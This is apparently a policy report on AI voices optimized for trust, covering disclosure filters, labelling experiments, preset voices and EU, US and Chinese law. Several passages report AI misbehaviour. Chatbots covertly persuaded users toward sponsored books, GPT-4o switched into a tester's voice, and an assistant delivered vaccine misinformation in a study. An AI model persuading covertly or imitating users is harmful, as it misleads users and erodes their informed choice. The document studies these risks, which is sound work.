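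A ring modulator multiplies the voice by a steady, low-frequency wave. Schneier and Raghavan suggest a frequency between 30 and 80 Hz and a strength of at least 20%, and expect companies to work out the best settings. One way to mix the effect with the original voice is

output = speech × (1 − m + m × sin(2πct))

where *m* is the strength, *c* is the frequency of the wave and *t* is the time in seconds. With *m* at 0.2 and *c* at 30 Hz, the loudness swings between 60% and 100% of the original 30 times a second. The multiplication also creates new tones. A 200 Hz tone in the voice remains, at 80% of its strength, and two weaker tones appear beside it at 170 and 230 Hz, each at 10%. The tones in a natural voiced sound are close to multiples of one basic pitch, but these additions usually aren't, so the voice sounds metallic.

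The filter takes little computing power and works in real time. Schneier and Raghavan made their samples with a 50-line program that an AI model wrote. Unlike a notice at the start of a call, the filter reminds listeners with every word that the voice is artificial. They say speech remains intelligible, but they support this with audio samples rather than a listening test.

The buzz would be hardest on people who rely on synthetic speech all day, such as some blind users, and people with hearing loss may find the filtered voice harder to follow than other listeners do. A sensible rule would let users switch the filter off on their own devices, since doing so wouldn't deceive anyone.

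Someone who has lost their speech to illness may use a synthetic copy of their former voice. A law requiring artificial voices to pass through a robotic-sounding filter would make that person sound like a robot to their own family. The European Commission exempts such assistive speech from the EU's duty to mark synthetic audio because the words come from a person. The law would need the same exemption, and someone would have to decide who qualifies.

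Schneier and Raghavan don't expect scammers to comply, but they think most AI speech will come from major companies' popular services, where the filter would still help. Even there, the filter could be removed from a recording. With the settings above, the multiplier never falls to zero, so anyone who works out its timing can divide a clean recording by it and recover the original voice. A stronger filter would be harder to reverse but less pleasant to hear.

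Partial compliance could even help scammers. If every well-known assistant buzzed, people might assume that a voice without a buzz was human and be less suspicious of a cloned voice asking for money.

The filter only partly addresses the problem of tuning voices for trust. It might reduce trust in general, since people in the meal experiment by Dubiel and colleagues were less likely to choose meals read by the older, flatter voice. But a company could still adjust the pace, pauses and warmth of the voice before it is filtered, and use A/B tests to find the version that is most persuasive with the filter on.

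### A test of sponsored labels

Disclosure is only useful if people take it into account. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* reports a text experiment that tested this for paid promotion, using current AI models. In it, 2,012 regular e-book readers browsed a catalogue of Kindle titles and picked one to receive. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

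Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot powered by one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards, they said whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which ones. Each participant's detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
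|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot actively persuaded | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot persuaded, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot persuaded and hid its intention | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The warning and labels lowered the share of participants who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Judging by the reported standard errors, the true effect could range from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of 1. Disclosure may have helped somewhat, but even a 12-point drop would leave almost half of participants choosing sponsored books, far more than when the chatbot merely listed those books first.

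The detection score doubled but was still low, given that people could see the labels. The researchers suspect that many didn't connect a "Sponsored" label with whether the chatbot was biased. Someone may take the label as information about the book and still think of the chatbot as a neutral adviser.

A later part of the experiment supports the same conclusion. Participants could swap their book for $1. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone decide again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three groups that had faced active persuasion, including the group that had seen the labels throughout. That group evidently learned something from the explanation that it had not learned from the labels. Most people who had kept their book still kept it, perhaps because they had come to want it.

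The chatbot was less persuasive when it hid its intention to persuade, probably because it had to be subtle. A company that wants sales may therefore prefer open persuasion with a label to subtle persuasion without one. Based on these figures, a labelling rule would cost the company little.

The experiment didn't test voices, and "Sponsored" is a different disclosure from "I'm an AI". Everyone who used the chatbot already knew it was a chatbot, yet 61.2% still chose a sponsored book. A spoken label might work less well than a written one, because it is gone after a second and the speaker can rush it or say it in a reassuring tone. It might also work better, because listeners can't skip it as easily.

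### Labels that identify AI

Telling people that an organization uses AI changes what they think of the organization. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom. Each person read about a political campaign that wanted to talk with them on an issue they cared about. The descriptions varied in whether the campaign would use a human or an AI chatbot and whether it wanted to inform or persuade.

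In both countries, people judged the AI version less acceptable, less beneficial and more threatening to their freedom to form their own opinions. They were also more inclined to avoid future contact and thought worse of the organization. An open intention to persuade had similar effects. These were opinions about a hypothetical conversation, so they don't show that the chatbot would have been less persuasive. People may disapprove of AI canvassers in general and still find a particular one convincing.

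This disapproval gives companies a reason to avoid disclosure or make it easy to miss. It could also discourage some companies from using AI callers at all, so a disclosure rule could have an effect even if the notice changed nobody's mind during the call.

Listeners who aren't told that a voice is artificial are unlikely to notice. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, played 20 clips to 47 people and asked them to mark any parts that sounded artificial. Half the clips mixed real and synthetic speech, and the rest were entirely one or the other. People detected fully synthetic speech at rates below chance. The task may partly explain this, since a cautious listener who marked only one suspicious word in a synthetic clip would get most of that clip wrong.

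Erscoi and Kinnunen also varied what people knew about the clips. Some were told that a malicious actor was targeting the platform's users, and others that they were evaluating a promising new technology. Some saw a label that vouched for the source of the audio. Neither the warning nor the label had an overall effect on accuracy, though with 47 people the study could have missed a moderate one. But listeners rated synthetic clips differently on qualities such as how mechanical they sounded, so they seem to have heard a difference without recognizing what it meant. A general warning that fake voices exist is therefore a poor substitute for a notice about the specific voice a person is hearing.

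### What listeners gain from knowing

A notice that a voice is artificial works well to correct one mistake, the belief that the caller is human. Someone who believes this may stay on the line out of politeness, assume the caller could get into trouble for lying, or think the sympathy in the voice is real. Once they know it is a machine, they can hang up without feeling rude or ask for a person. This is a good reason to require the notice on phone calls, where people have few other ways to tell.

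Most people who use a voice assistant already know it is artificial, because they opened an app and chose to talk to an AI. People in Busby's phone experiment also knew they would be talking to an AI, and it still shifted their attitudes. If Schmitt is right that people treat lifelike voices as human out of habit, telling them again that the voice is artificial won't change that.

Disclosing what a voice was optimized for would at least give users relevant information. A person who hears that a company chose a voice because it sold more subscriptions has a reason to compare prices before accepting an offer. But they would have to remember this when the offer came, and the shopping experiment suggests that many people don't apply the information on a label.

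A company can also tune a voice after adding the notice. If every call opens with "I'm an AI assistant" and the company tests several voices, keeping the one that gets customers to accept most often, it will choose the voice that works best on people who have just heard the notice.

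## Fixed voices and voices the user chooses

A company that gives a notice at the start of a call can still adjust the voice however it likes afterwards. A fixed-persona policy would restrict this by limiting the assistant to a few published voices that do not adapt to the user. The company could not switch a customer to a gentler voice to get them to buy more, or generate a voice that resembles the customer's own.

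Users could still pick from the set. The policy would also have to allow some variation in delivery, since reading a joke and a medical diagnosis in the same tone would be unpleasant and sometimes cruel. A workable rule might let delivery depend on what the assistant is saying and on what the user asks for, such as slower speech, but not on what the company has learned about the listener. Even this rule is hard to apply to full-duplex models. GPT-Live, for example, has to fit its pauses to the person speaking to avoid interrupting them.

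| Approach | Who decides what a user hears | How outsiders can test it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed voices | The company sets the range and the user picks from it | Test each published voice | The company can tune the whole set for trust before publishing it |
| Customization | The user, sometimes by describing a new voice | Test the voices people choose most | People may choose a voice that makes them too trusting |
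| Personalization | Software, using data about the user | Use the company's data or many test accounts | Users may not notice the changes |

Limiting who assigns voices matters more than limiting how many there are. Suppose one user's trust in different voices follows a bell curve, and a company can find out which voice that user trusts most. The most trusted of nine voices will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above that user's mean, and the most trusted of a hundred will be about 2.5 above it. A company limited to nine voices would therefore keep about 60% of the gain in trust it would get from a hundred, as long as it could decide who hears which. If users chose instead, they might still pick the voice they trust most, but they might also pick the funniest or the easiest to hear.

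### How GPT-4o kept to its preset voices

OpenAI gave GPT-4o something close to a fixed set of voices in 2024, though its main concern was impersonation. A model that generates speech directly can in principle produce any voice, including one it has just received as input. OpenAI feared that people would use this ability to commit fraud or spread false information in someone else's voice.

OpenAI made preset voices with actors and used them in the ideal answers GPT-4o learned from during post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's behaviour. It also added a classifier, a separate program that checked GPT-4o's speech against the selected preset as it talked and blocked the output if the speaker didn't match.

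For English conversations, the classifier had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 1.0:

precision = correct alarms / all alarms

recall = correct alarms / all real deviations

If the model strayed from its preset voice 96 times, a recall of 1.0 means the classifier caught all 96. A precision of 0.96 means it also raised about four false alarms, so 96 of its 100 alarms were correct.

These figures don't show how often the classifier interrupts ordinary conversations, because precision depends on how common deviations are in the test. If half the test conversations contained a deviation, the classifier would have raised false alarms in about 4% of the normal ones (4 in 96). At the same error rate, if only one real conversation in a thousand contained a deviation, about 98% of the alarms would be false. OpenAI didn't publish the share of test conversations that contained deviations. It acknowledged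 that the system disconnected more non-English conversations than necessary, even though the test figures for other languages were almost the same as for English (0.95 and 1.0).

GPT-4o sometimes switched to a different voice without anyone asking it to. In one test recording, it shouted "No!" and continued in a voice similar to the tester's. OpenAI linked some of these rare cases to short, often inaudible messages that users sent by coughing or by talking in a noisy place such as a car. The model may have mixed up the turns and continued the user's side of the conversation.

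The classifier checks that the voice matches the preset, so it blocks a copy of the user's voice as readily as a copy of a celebrity's. This also protects users from a voice that gains their trust by resembling their own, the effect Hyun found for timbre. But OpenAI reports only that the classifier caught every "meaningful" deviation in its tests, without defining the word, and a voice that moved a tenth of the way towards the user's might still pass.

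The classifier also checks only who seems to be speaking. The preset voice Ember could become softer and more sympathetic for one user and would presumably still match Ember. Enforcing a fixed persona would require a second test, such as playing the same request in many users' voices and comparing the pitch, pace and loudness of the replies. OpenAI already has much of what this test would need. To check whether GPT-4o served all speakers equally well, it gave the model questions in 27 English voices from a wide range of countries. It found no significant difference in the quality of the answers, but it scored only their text, not how they were spoken.

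### ChatGPT's voices and developers' custom voices

GPT-Live came out in July 2026 with nine predefined voices and safeguards against imitating a real person. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice* now lists 15 more for the Live mode, mostly in pairs for particular languages. Each of the original nine has a short description, such as "Confident and optimistic" for Ember and "Calm and affirming" for Spruce. People choose a voice before their first conversation. If they switch voices during a conversation, ChatGPT starts a new call, so the change is easy to notice. They can also ask for a different tone or pace.

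This is roughly what a fixed-persona policy would require of the voices themselves. But OpenAI has not promised that delivery won't adapt to the user, and businesses that build on its models have much more freedom. In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) described custom voices for approved customers as a way for an organization to have its own "brand voice". Since October 2026, any developer who uses GPT-Live has been able to create a voice by describing it in words. One of OpenAI's examples begins "A calm, reassuring adult voice for a customer support assistant".

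A voice created from a description must sound adult, and developers may not request one that imitates a named person, a public figure or a fictional character. They must tell listeners that the speech is AI-generated and leave any watermark in place. Copying a voice from a recording is still limited to approved customers. The speaker must read a set consent sentence aloud, and the voice sample must come from the same person. Microsoft has a similar rule for its custom voices, and its consent sentence also includes the name of the company that will use the voice.

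These conditions protect people from being imitated and listeners from mistaking a machine for a human. None of them limits a developer's reasons for choosing a voice, although OpenAI's general usage policies forbid intentionally misleading people. The guide suggests changing one quality at a time and comparing the results. This is sensible advice for making a voice clear, and it would work equally well for making a voice persuasive.

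An organization can save up to 100 described voices and 20 copied ones. That is too few to make a new voice for every customer of a large business, but the calculation above suggests that 100 voices are plenty for matching customers to voices they trust. The developer has to select the voice before a session starts, so it can't change voices during a call, but it can select a different one for each caller.

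### A voice assistant that gave vaccine misinformation

Letting users choose the voice seems like the obvious alternative to fixed and adaptive voices. In *Busting the one-voice-fits-all myth* (2023), a team from the New Jersey Institute of Technology and Penn State University, led by Eugene Cho Snyder, tested how this choice affects trust when the assistant is wrong.

The researchers asked 401 people online how extraverted they were and whether they had had a COVID-19 vaccine. They then randomly assigned each person to one of three groups:

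- The control group got an extraverted or introverted voice at random.
- The customization group picked one of five voices.
- The personalization group heard that the assistant would match their personality, but in fact also got a voice at random.

Participants rated the assistant after hearing a short introduction from it. They then played clips in which it gave misinformation in answer to questions such as "Who should NOT get the COVID-19 vaccine?" They rated the assistant again, rated the credibility of what it said, and answered questions about vaccination. Afterwards, the researchers told everyone which claims were false.

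People who felt that the assistant's personality was like their own rated it as more trustworthy, whether or not it really was similar. The link between felt similarity and credibility was stronger among people who had chosen the voice themselves, according to Penn State's account in Neuroscience News, *Siri and Alexa Reimagined*. The content was misinformation, so choice seems to have made these people's trust less well calibrated. However, the researchers couldn't randomize how similar a voice felt, and people who agreed with an answer may have felt closer to the voice that gave it.

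The effect on vaccination went the other way. NJIT's *Voice Assistants 'Like Us' Affect How Users Process Misinformation, Study Suggests* reports that 108 participants were unvaccinated and that 41 of them (38%) said after the misinformation that they would get vaccinated. Of those 41, 25 had heard a voice with a personality like their own. NJIT also says that half of the unvaccinated people with a matching voice changed their minds, which implies these figures:

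| Voice | Unvaccinated people | Said they would get vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Similar personality | 50 | 25 (50%) |
| Different personality | 58 | 16 (28%) |

The difference is 22 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 18, so the true effect could be very small or very large. S. Shyam Sundar, a co-author at Penn State, had expected a similar voice to make misinformation more believable. He suggests that people listened to the similar voice more carefully and noticed the attempt to persuade them. But unvaccinated participants had not necessarily decided against vaccination, and the study had no comparison group that heard accurate information or no message, so some of the 41 might have said yes anyway. Sundar wants other researchers to replicate the result before anyone applies it.

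The study is evidence against the view that a voice is harmless because the user picked it. People who choose how an assistant sounds can still misjudge what it tells them. It would also be a mistake to conclude that a matching voice protects people from misinformation.

### Accents, hearing and age

A small set of voices can't suit everybody. In 2024, testers sometimes heard a non-native accent when GPT-4o spoke languages other than English, and OpenAI warned that GPT-Live could have the same problem in certain languages. OpenAI lists ChatGPT's newer voices under English and seven other languages, but not Polish or Swahili. Speakers of those two languages can still use the original nine voices, which OpenAI doesn't list under any language.

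Hearing loss is another reason to offer a variety of voices. Age-related hearing loss usually affects high-pitched sounds first, so an older person may find some voices much easier to follow than others. ChatGPT users can ask it to talk more slowly, but they can't set an exact speed. A fixed-persona policy should allow speed controls, because someone who slows a voice down to understand it can better judge what the assistant says.

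Some people also depend on features of a particular voice system. A small petition, *Ensure Accessibility in OpenAI's Voice Interface* (2025), asked OpenAI to keep ChatGPT's older voice mode, or offer an alternative with live transcription, for people with diverse speech patterns.

A company could meet many of these needs by publishing more voices. Two hundred voices would still fit the policy's purpose if users chose among them and none adapted to its listener. But somebody would have to test each added voice for its effect on trust.

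### Gender in default and adaptive voices

In the 2010s, critics objected that Siri and Alexa were "female by default" and fitted the stereotype of a secretary, according to *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice* (2026). A policy that made such a default permanent would preserve the stereotype. Optimizing for users' approval could also produce a stereotyped voice. *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (2025) cites research in which men preferred apologetic voice assistants that sounded female to ones that sounded male. A company that used those men's ratings to choose a voice for apologies would choose a female-sounding one.

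Adding a second voice doesn't fully solve the problem. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) discusses an agent with a single default voice. A faculty member later asked for a female alternative. If the two versions had the same personality, users would be choosing on gender alone, but if the designers made the female version warmer or more deferential, they would be building a gender stereotype into its character.

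Keeping personality equal across voices is difficult. In *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* (2026), listeners could tell an introverted voice from an extraverted one when the voices were female, but not when they were male. ChatGPT has no single default voice because users must choose one at the start, and its voice descriptions mention character but not gender.

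Another problem with adaptive voices is that the system has to guess who is speaking. *Voice or Stereotype?* (2026) tested five speech models on stereotypically masculine, neutral and feminine passages, each read in a male and a female voice. The content shifted all five models' judgments of the speaker's gender towards the stereotype. Each step in content, such as from neutral to feminine, multiplied the odds of the matching judgment by between 1.7 and 24, which would raise a 50% chance to between 63% and 96%. A system that picked its voice to suit the user's gender could therefore respond to a woman who talks about engineering as if she were a man.

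OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse when users ask it to infer a speaker's gender identity, personality or intelligence from audio, because such guesses may be biased. An assistant that adapted its voice to the same guesses without telling the user would have the same problem, and the user would not know there was a guess to dispute.

### Attachment to a fixed voice

Users' reactions to OpenAI's plans in 2025 suggest that people are no less likely to become attached to a voice that never adapts. In August the company announced that on 9 September it would retire Standard Voice Mode, the older system that read a text model's answers aloud. Standard was about as close to a fixed voice as ChatGPT has had, because it worked from a transcript and couldn't adjust to how a user sounded.

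Many users protested. One, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI brings back Standard Voice Mode after ChatGPT users pushed back hard*, was "devastated" about losing Cove after more than a year and described the voice as "calm, neutral, consistent". In the OpenAI forum thread *Please don't retire standard voice*, another called the emotional support that standard voice gave people a humanitarian concern. A third described being in a "grieving state". The Cove user liked the voice partly for its consistency, so keeping a voice fixed could strengthen some people's attachment to it.

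Other complaints were practical. People in the thread *Standard Voice retirement will break workflows for Pro users* said that the newer mode gave less complete answers and couldn't use tools they had connected to ChatGPT. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT users complain about losing Standard voice mode*, some objected that the newer mode paraphrased and skipped details, while Standard had read out the full reply. Users were partly attached to the content of Standard's answers, and we can't tell from the protests how much they also valued the way it sounded.

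The same mixture appeared when OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o model itself. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found that some protesters had built their work around the model and others had formed a bond with it. Taking away their choice helped turn private complaints into a public protest.

Forum posts don't show how common attachment is, because contented users have little reason to write them. The petition *Keep ChatGPT's Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Original Voices PERMANENT* has apparently drawn 663 signatures, a tiny number compared with ChatGPT's audience. That would fit OpenAI's usage data, where strong emotional involvement was concentrated in a small group. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, every participant who used voice heard one of two presets, and people who used ChatGPT more still tended to be more dependent.

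On the day it had planned to retire Standard, OpenAI reversed its decision, saying that the mode was "special to many", and it still offers Standard. The newer system had voices with the same nine names, but users who loved Cove in Standard did not accept the new Cove as a replacement. OpenAI then remastered all nine voices for GPT-Live. A policy that fixed only the names would do little for people who rely on a voice. To help them, the company would have to publish a recording of each version, announce changes in advance and keep the old version available for a while.

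A company couldn't promise to keep every voice forever, though. OpenAI withdrew its Sky voice within a week of the demonstration that made it famous. A company that found one of its voices made people accept bad advice should be able to act as fast, even if some users would miss that voice.

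## Limits on what a voice may be optimized for

Limits on optimization apply when a company decides which voices to offer. They restrict the results it may select for, or require it to check how a voice affects users. Without such limits, a company could publish its voices, keep them fixed and let users choose among them, but still have picked every voice because it sold the most subscriptions in testing.

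### Three possible limits

The table runs from the strictest limit to the most permissive.

| Limit | What it would stop | How a developer could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers may not select or train any voice for acceptance, spending or session length | A/B tests that keep whichever voice sells more | Select for pleasantness, which may raise sales anyway |
| Developers may not adapt a voice to individual users for those purposes | A gentler voice for a customer who buys more when it is gentle | Adapt for "comfort", or adapt to small groups |
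| Developers may tune for anything but must test the effect on users before release | Voices that make people accept wrong answers | Test with mistakes that are easy to spot |

**A ban on certain targets** is simple to state but would stop some good uses. A hospital that tunes its medication reminders so that more patients take their pills is optimizing for acceptance, and a language school may have good reasons to want longer lessons. The rule could exempt such cases, or it could allow acceptance as a target only if the developer also penalizes a voice when users accept its mistakes. Inspectors would need the developer's records to enforce the rule, because nobody can tell from a finished voice what it was optimized for.

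Pleasantness is the obvious stand-in. In the meal experiment, Dubiel and colleagues found that a voice's ratings for engagement, ease of understanding and fit with the subject carried over into people's choices. How much a developer gains from a stand-in depends on its correlation with acceptance across voices, *ρ*. If both scores follow a bell curve,

gain from selecting on the stand-in = ρ × gain from selecting on acceptance

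Suppose the correlation *ρ* is 0.6 (an invented figure). Picking the most pleasant of 100 voices would then raise acceptance 60% as much as picking the most persuasive of them, or about as much as picking the most persuasive of nine. So the ban would reduce the effect without ending it. The correlation could also be much lower. Dubiel and colleagues cite an experiment in which people trusted an older type of synthetic voice more than a lifelike one.

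**A ban on adapting voices to individuals** to increase sales or session length would be narrower. It would cover the kind of tuning that comes closest to counting as manipulation under all of philosophers' accounts, while still allowing casting and company-wide A/B tests. To work, it would also have to cover adapting voices to groups. Otherwise a company could use results like those from Jia and colleagues' sales calls to choose a voice for "women in large cities at weekends" without adapting it to any one person.

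**Permission with testing** depends on how a voice affects its users, so a developer gains nothing by saying it optimized for pleasantness rather than trust. It is hard to design a test that a company can't easily pass with a harmful voice. Existing laws contain parts of all three limits, though legislators didn't write those laws with trust-optimized voices in mind.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

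Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025. The ban applies only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a decision people would not otherwise have made.
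4. That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, more than twice the maximum for breaking the disclosure rules in Article 50. Partly for that reason, the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* call for reading the ban narrowly. Like the Commission's guidelines on disclosure, they aren't binding.

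A tuned voice could meet the second condition. The Commission's examples of manipulative techniques include persuasive messages tailored to someone's personal data and background audio that alters people's mood. Its examples of subliminal audio are mostly sounds too quiet or too well hidden to notice. People can hear a warm voice, but the guidelines also describe influence as subliminal when people remain unaware of how it works or what effect it has. On a broad reading, that could include a voice that becomes gentler when doing so increases sales.

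Manipulation doesn't have to be intentional to count. The Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because they earn high scores in training on human feedback. The same thing could happen when a company tunes a voice to listeners' preferences, so it couldn't defend a harmful voice by saying it had only asked listeners which clip was more pleasant. It would have a better defence if the manipulation was incidental and it had taken suitable precautions against likely harm.

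A minor influence doesn't meet the third condition. Authorities normally consider the effect on the average person in the group the system targets, but when manipulation is highly personalized, they may consider the effect on a specific individual instead. This is useful for assessing adaptive voices, since a voice that barely affects the average customer may strongly affect the one it adapted to.

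Most voices tuned for trust would fall outside the ban because the fourth condition requires significant harm. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and authorities weigh how severe it is, how long it lasts, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. But it must still be significant for each individual. If a shopping assistant's voice led ten million people to waste €2 each, they would lose €20 million in total, but the voice would probably still be legal under Article 5.

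*Recital 29* of the Act, in the explanatory text before the articles, adds that common and legitimate commercial practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with the law. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a law firm's summary, lists systems that the Commission thinks unlikely to cause significant harm, including AI companions designed to make users more engaged, provided they use no manipulative or deceptive practices. But the Commission's examples of psychological harm include a companion app that imitates human speech and emotion, makes its users dependent and may contribute to suicidal behaviour. A developer who tunes a companion's voice for session length can't know in advance which description will fit. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the threshold is high and partly very subjective.

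Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social and economic situation. Authorities must show that such a system caused or is likely to cause significant harm, but not that it impaired an informed decision. A voice tuned to sell older people insurance they don't need could break this rule. Loneliness doesn't count as a social or economic situation, though Article 5(1)(a) may protect lonely people.

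The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 kept the manipulation ban and added two others. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the new bans cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. They took effect on 2 December 2026 and don't affect how a developer tunes a voice.

Article 5 therefore allows ordinary tuning of a voice for trust, such as choosing one warm voice for everyone, but it probably prohibits a voice that adapts to push people in debt towards ruinous loans.

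### Unfair and deceptive practices

European consumer law sets a lower threshold. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 applies to practices likely to make an average consumer take a purchasing decision they would not otherwise have taken. Authorities need not prove that a practice changed anyone's behaviour or caused significant harm, but they must show that it was misleading, aggressive or contrary to professional diligence, the standard of care people can expect from an honest business.

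The EU's Court of Justice has held that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision. In 2024 it added that an average consumer may have cognitive biases. A seller that chose a voice because customers accepted worse offers when they heard it would therefore face more legal risk under this directive than under the AI Act. Shops have long hired pleasant staff, so a pleasant voice alone is unlikely to violate the directive.

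Data protection law also requires companies to use personal data fairly, and adaptive voices usually rely on such data. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the EU's data protection board counts deceptive patterns as unfair if they lead people into decisions that weaken the protection of their data. This could apply to a fitness app whose voice talks people into handing over their medical history.

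In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair and deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it meets three conditions:

- It causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
- Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury.
- Benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

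The Commission has applied these rules to interface design. In 2022, Epic Games agreed to pay $245 million over allegations that confusing buttons in its game Fortnite caused players to incur unwanted charges.

Ordinary tuning of a voice for trust is unlikely to be deceptive, because a warm tone conveys no definite claim that could be false. A company is more likely to deceive customers if it doesn't tell them that a voice adapts to increase sales, since many would want to know.

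A voice that sells bad offers could also be unfair under US law. Under FTC policy since 1980, a small harm to many people can be substantial, so the €2 losses that Article 5 doesn't cover might count. Customers also can't easily avoid an influence they don't notice. But the FTC would have to show that the voice caused the losses and that its benefits, such as clearer speech, didn't outweigh them.

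The best evidence would often come from the company's own experiments. A firm that tests its voices on bad offers creates a record that a regulator could use against it, so unless such tests are compulsory, companies have a reason to measure only sales.

### China's measures on humanlike AI

China has come closest to limiting what developers may aim for. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Chen's (2026) *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*. In a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, Article 10 forbids providers to give their services goals such as replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology, or leading users into addiction or dependence.

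Article 8 prohibits providers from pandering to users so much that they induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage users' real relationships. It also prohibits them from using psychological manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their legitimate rights and interests. Unlike the EU's ban, this second rule doesn't require the harm to be significant.

The measures cover services that simulate human personality and communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. The December 2025 draft was less clear and, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), could have meant only AI companions or virtually all chatbots. The final text excludes customer service, factual question answering, work assistants and education, unless they involve continuing emotional interaction.

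The measures therefore don't cover a shopping assistant with a trusted voice, but they do cover a companion that chats every evening and sometimes recommends products. They might or might not cover a general assistant that people also confide in. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the measures are unlikely to apply to providers based outside China.

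Even for companions, Article 10 names outcomes, not the metrics developers use, so a company that selects voices by how often users return could say its goal is satisfaction. Article 8 weakens this excuse because it also covers what the company actually does to users.

Providers must assess safety before launch, and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. They report these assessments to the provincial authorities. The assessments must cover, among other things, how long people use the service, how it handles emergencies and how the provider processes training data, but they don't specifically have to cover whether a voice makes people accept bad advice.

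Two other articles matter for spoken conversations. One requires providers to remind users of the time whenever they have used the service continuously for more than two hours. The other requires the service to stop promptly when someone asks to leave, including by voice, and forbids it from talking further to keep them there. A companion that answered "Already?" in a hurt voice and carried on would break the second rule, even if that reply made sessions longer in tests.

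The fines are small, ranging from 10,000 to 200,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $30,000). The upper half of that range applies only when a violation endangers people's lives or health and has harmful consequences. In serious cases, authorities can also order a provider to stop the service, which would cost a popular app far more.

### Voiceprints and matching a user's voice

Hyun's research suggests that a company could gain trust by giving each user a voice close to their own, but it would first have to measure the user's voice. Some American states restrict companies from saving samples of people's voices and reusing them to sell things, although Nautilus writes that no regulations prevent this.

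Under Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act, a private company must get a person's written release before collecting their voiceprint, and must first tell them in writing why it wants the voiceprint and how long it will keep it. The company may not sell or otherwise profit from voiceprints. People can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly. Texas also requires notice and consent before a business captures a voiceprint for a commercial purpose, but only the state's attorney general can enforce that law.

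The Illinois law protects voiceprints but not recordings, and it doesn't define "voiceprint." The term usually means a set of measurements that can identify a speaker. Speaker-recognition software has traditionally used the same coefficients Hyun used to measure timbre, so a list of them might qualify. A company could argue that it only compares voices and never identifies anyone. But in 2022 a federal judge refused to dismiss a customer's claim that McDonald's had collected voiceprints through software that took drive-through orders, so a developer can't rely on courts accepting that argument early in a case.

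EU law gives biometric data special protection only when a company processes it to identify someone uniquely. Matching a user's timbre might fall outside that protection, though the ordinary rules on personal data would still apply. Chinese law classes biometric data as sensitive personal information, and providers of humanlike services in China need separate consent before they train models on such information from users' conversations.

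These rules require consent but don't forbid matching an assistant's voice to the user's. A user may tick a box at sign-up without realizing that the company will make the assistant sound like them because similar voices are persuasive. A company could also avoid voiceprints by asking users where they grew up and giving the assistant an accent from that area.

### A worked audit

None of these laws requires a company to measure whether a voice makes people trust wrong answers. An audit could measure this by comparing how often users accept right and wrong answers.

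An assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. One group of users hears the answers in voice A, and another hears the same answers in voice B.

| | Voice A | Voice B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 56 of 80 (70%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 8 of 20 (40%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| All answers accepted | 64% | 88% |
| Gap between right and wrong | 30 points | 10 points |

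Users are much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones with voice B than with voice A. About 82% of the answers they accept from voice B are right, compared with 87.5% for voice A. But a company that looked only at trust would choose voice B, because users accept 88% of its answers and only 64% of voice A's. The company could even claim better calibration, since 88% is closer than 64% to the assistant's actual accuracy of 80%.

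That doesn't settle which voice is better for users. Voice B leads them to accept 16 more right answers and 8 more wrong ones. If accepting a right answer gains them *g* and accepting a wrong one costs them *c*, voice B is better when

16g > 8c, which means c < 2g

The harm from a wrong answer must be less than twice the benefit of a right one. This is probably true for song recommendations, because the user just skips a bad song. For doses of medicine, one mistake can easily do more harm than many correct answers do good.

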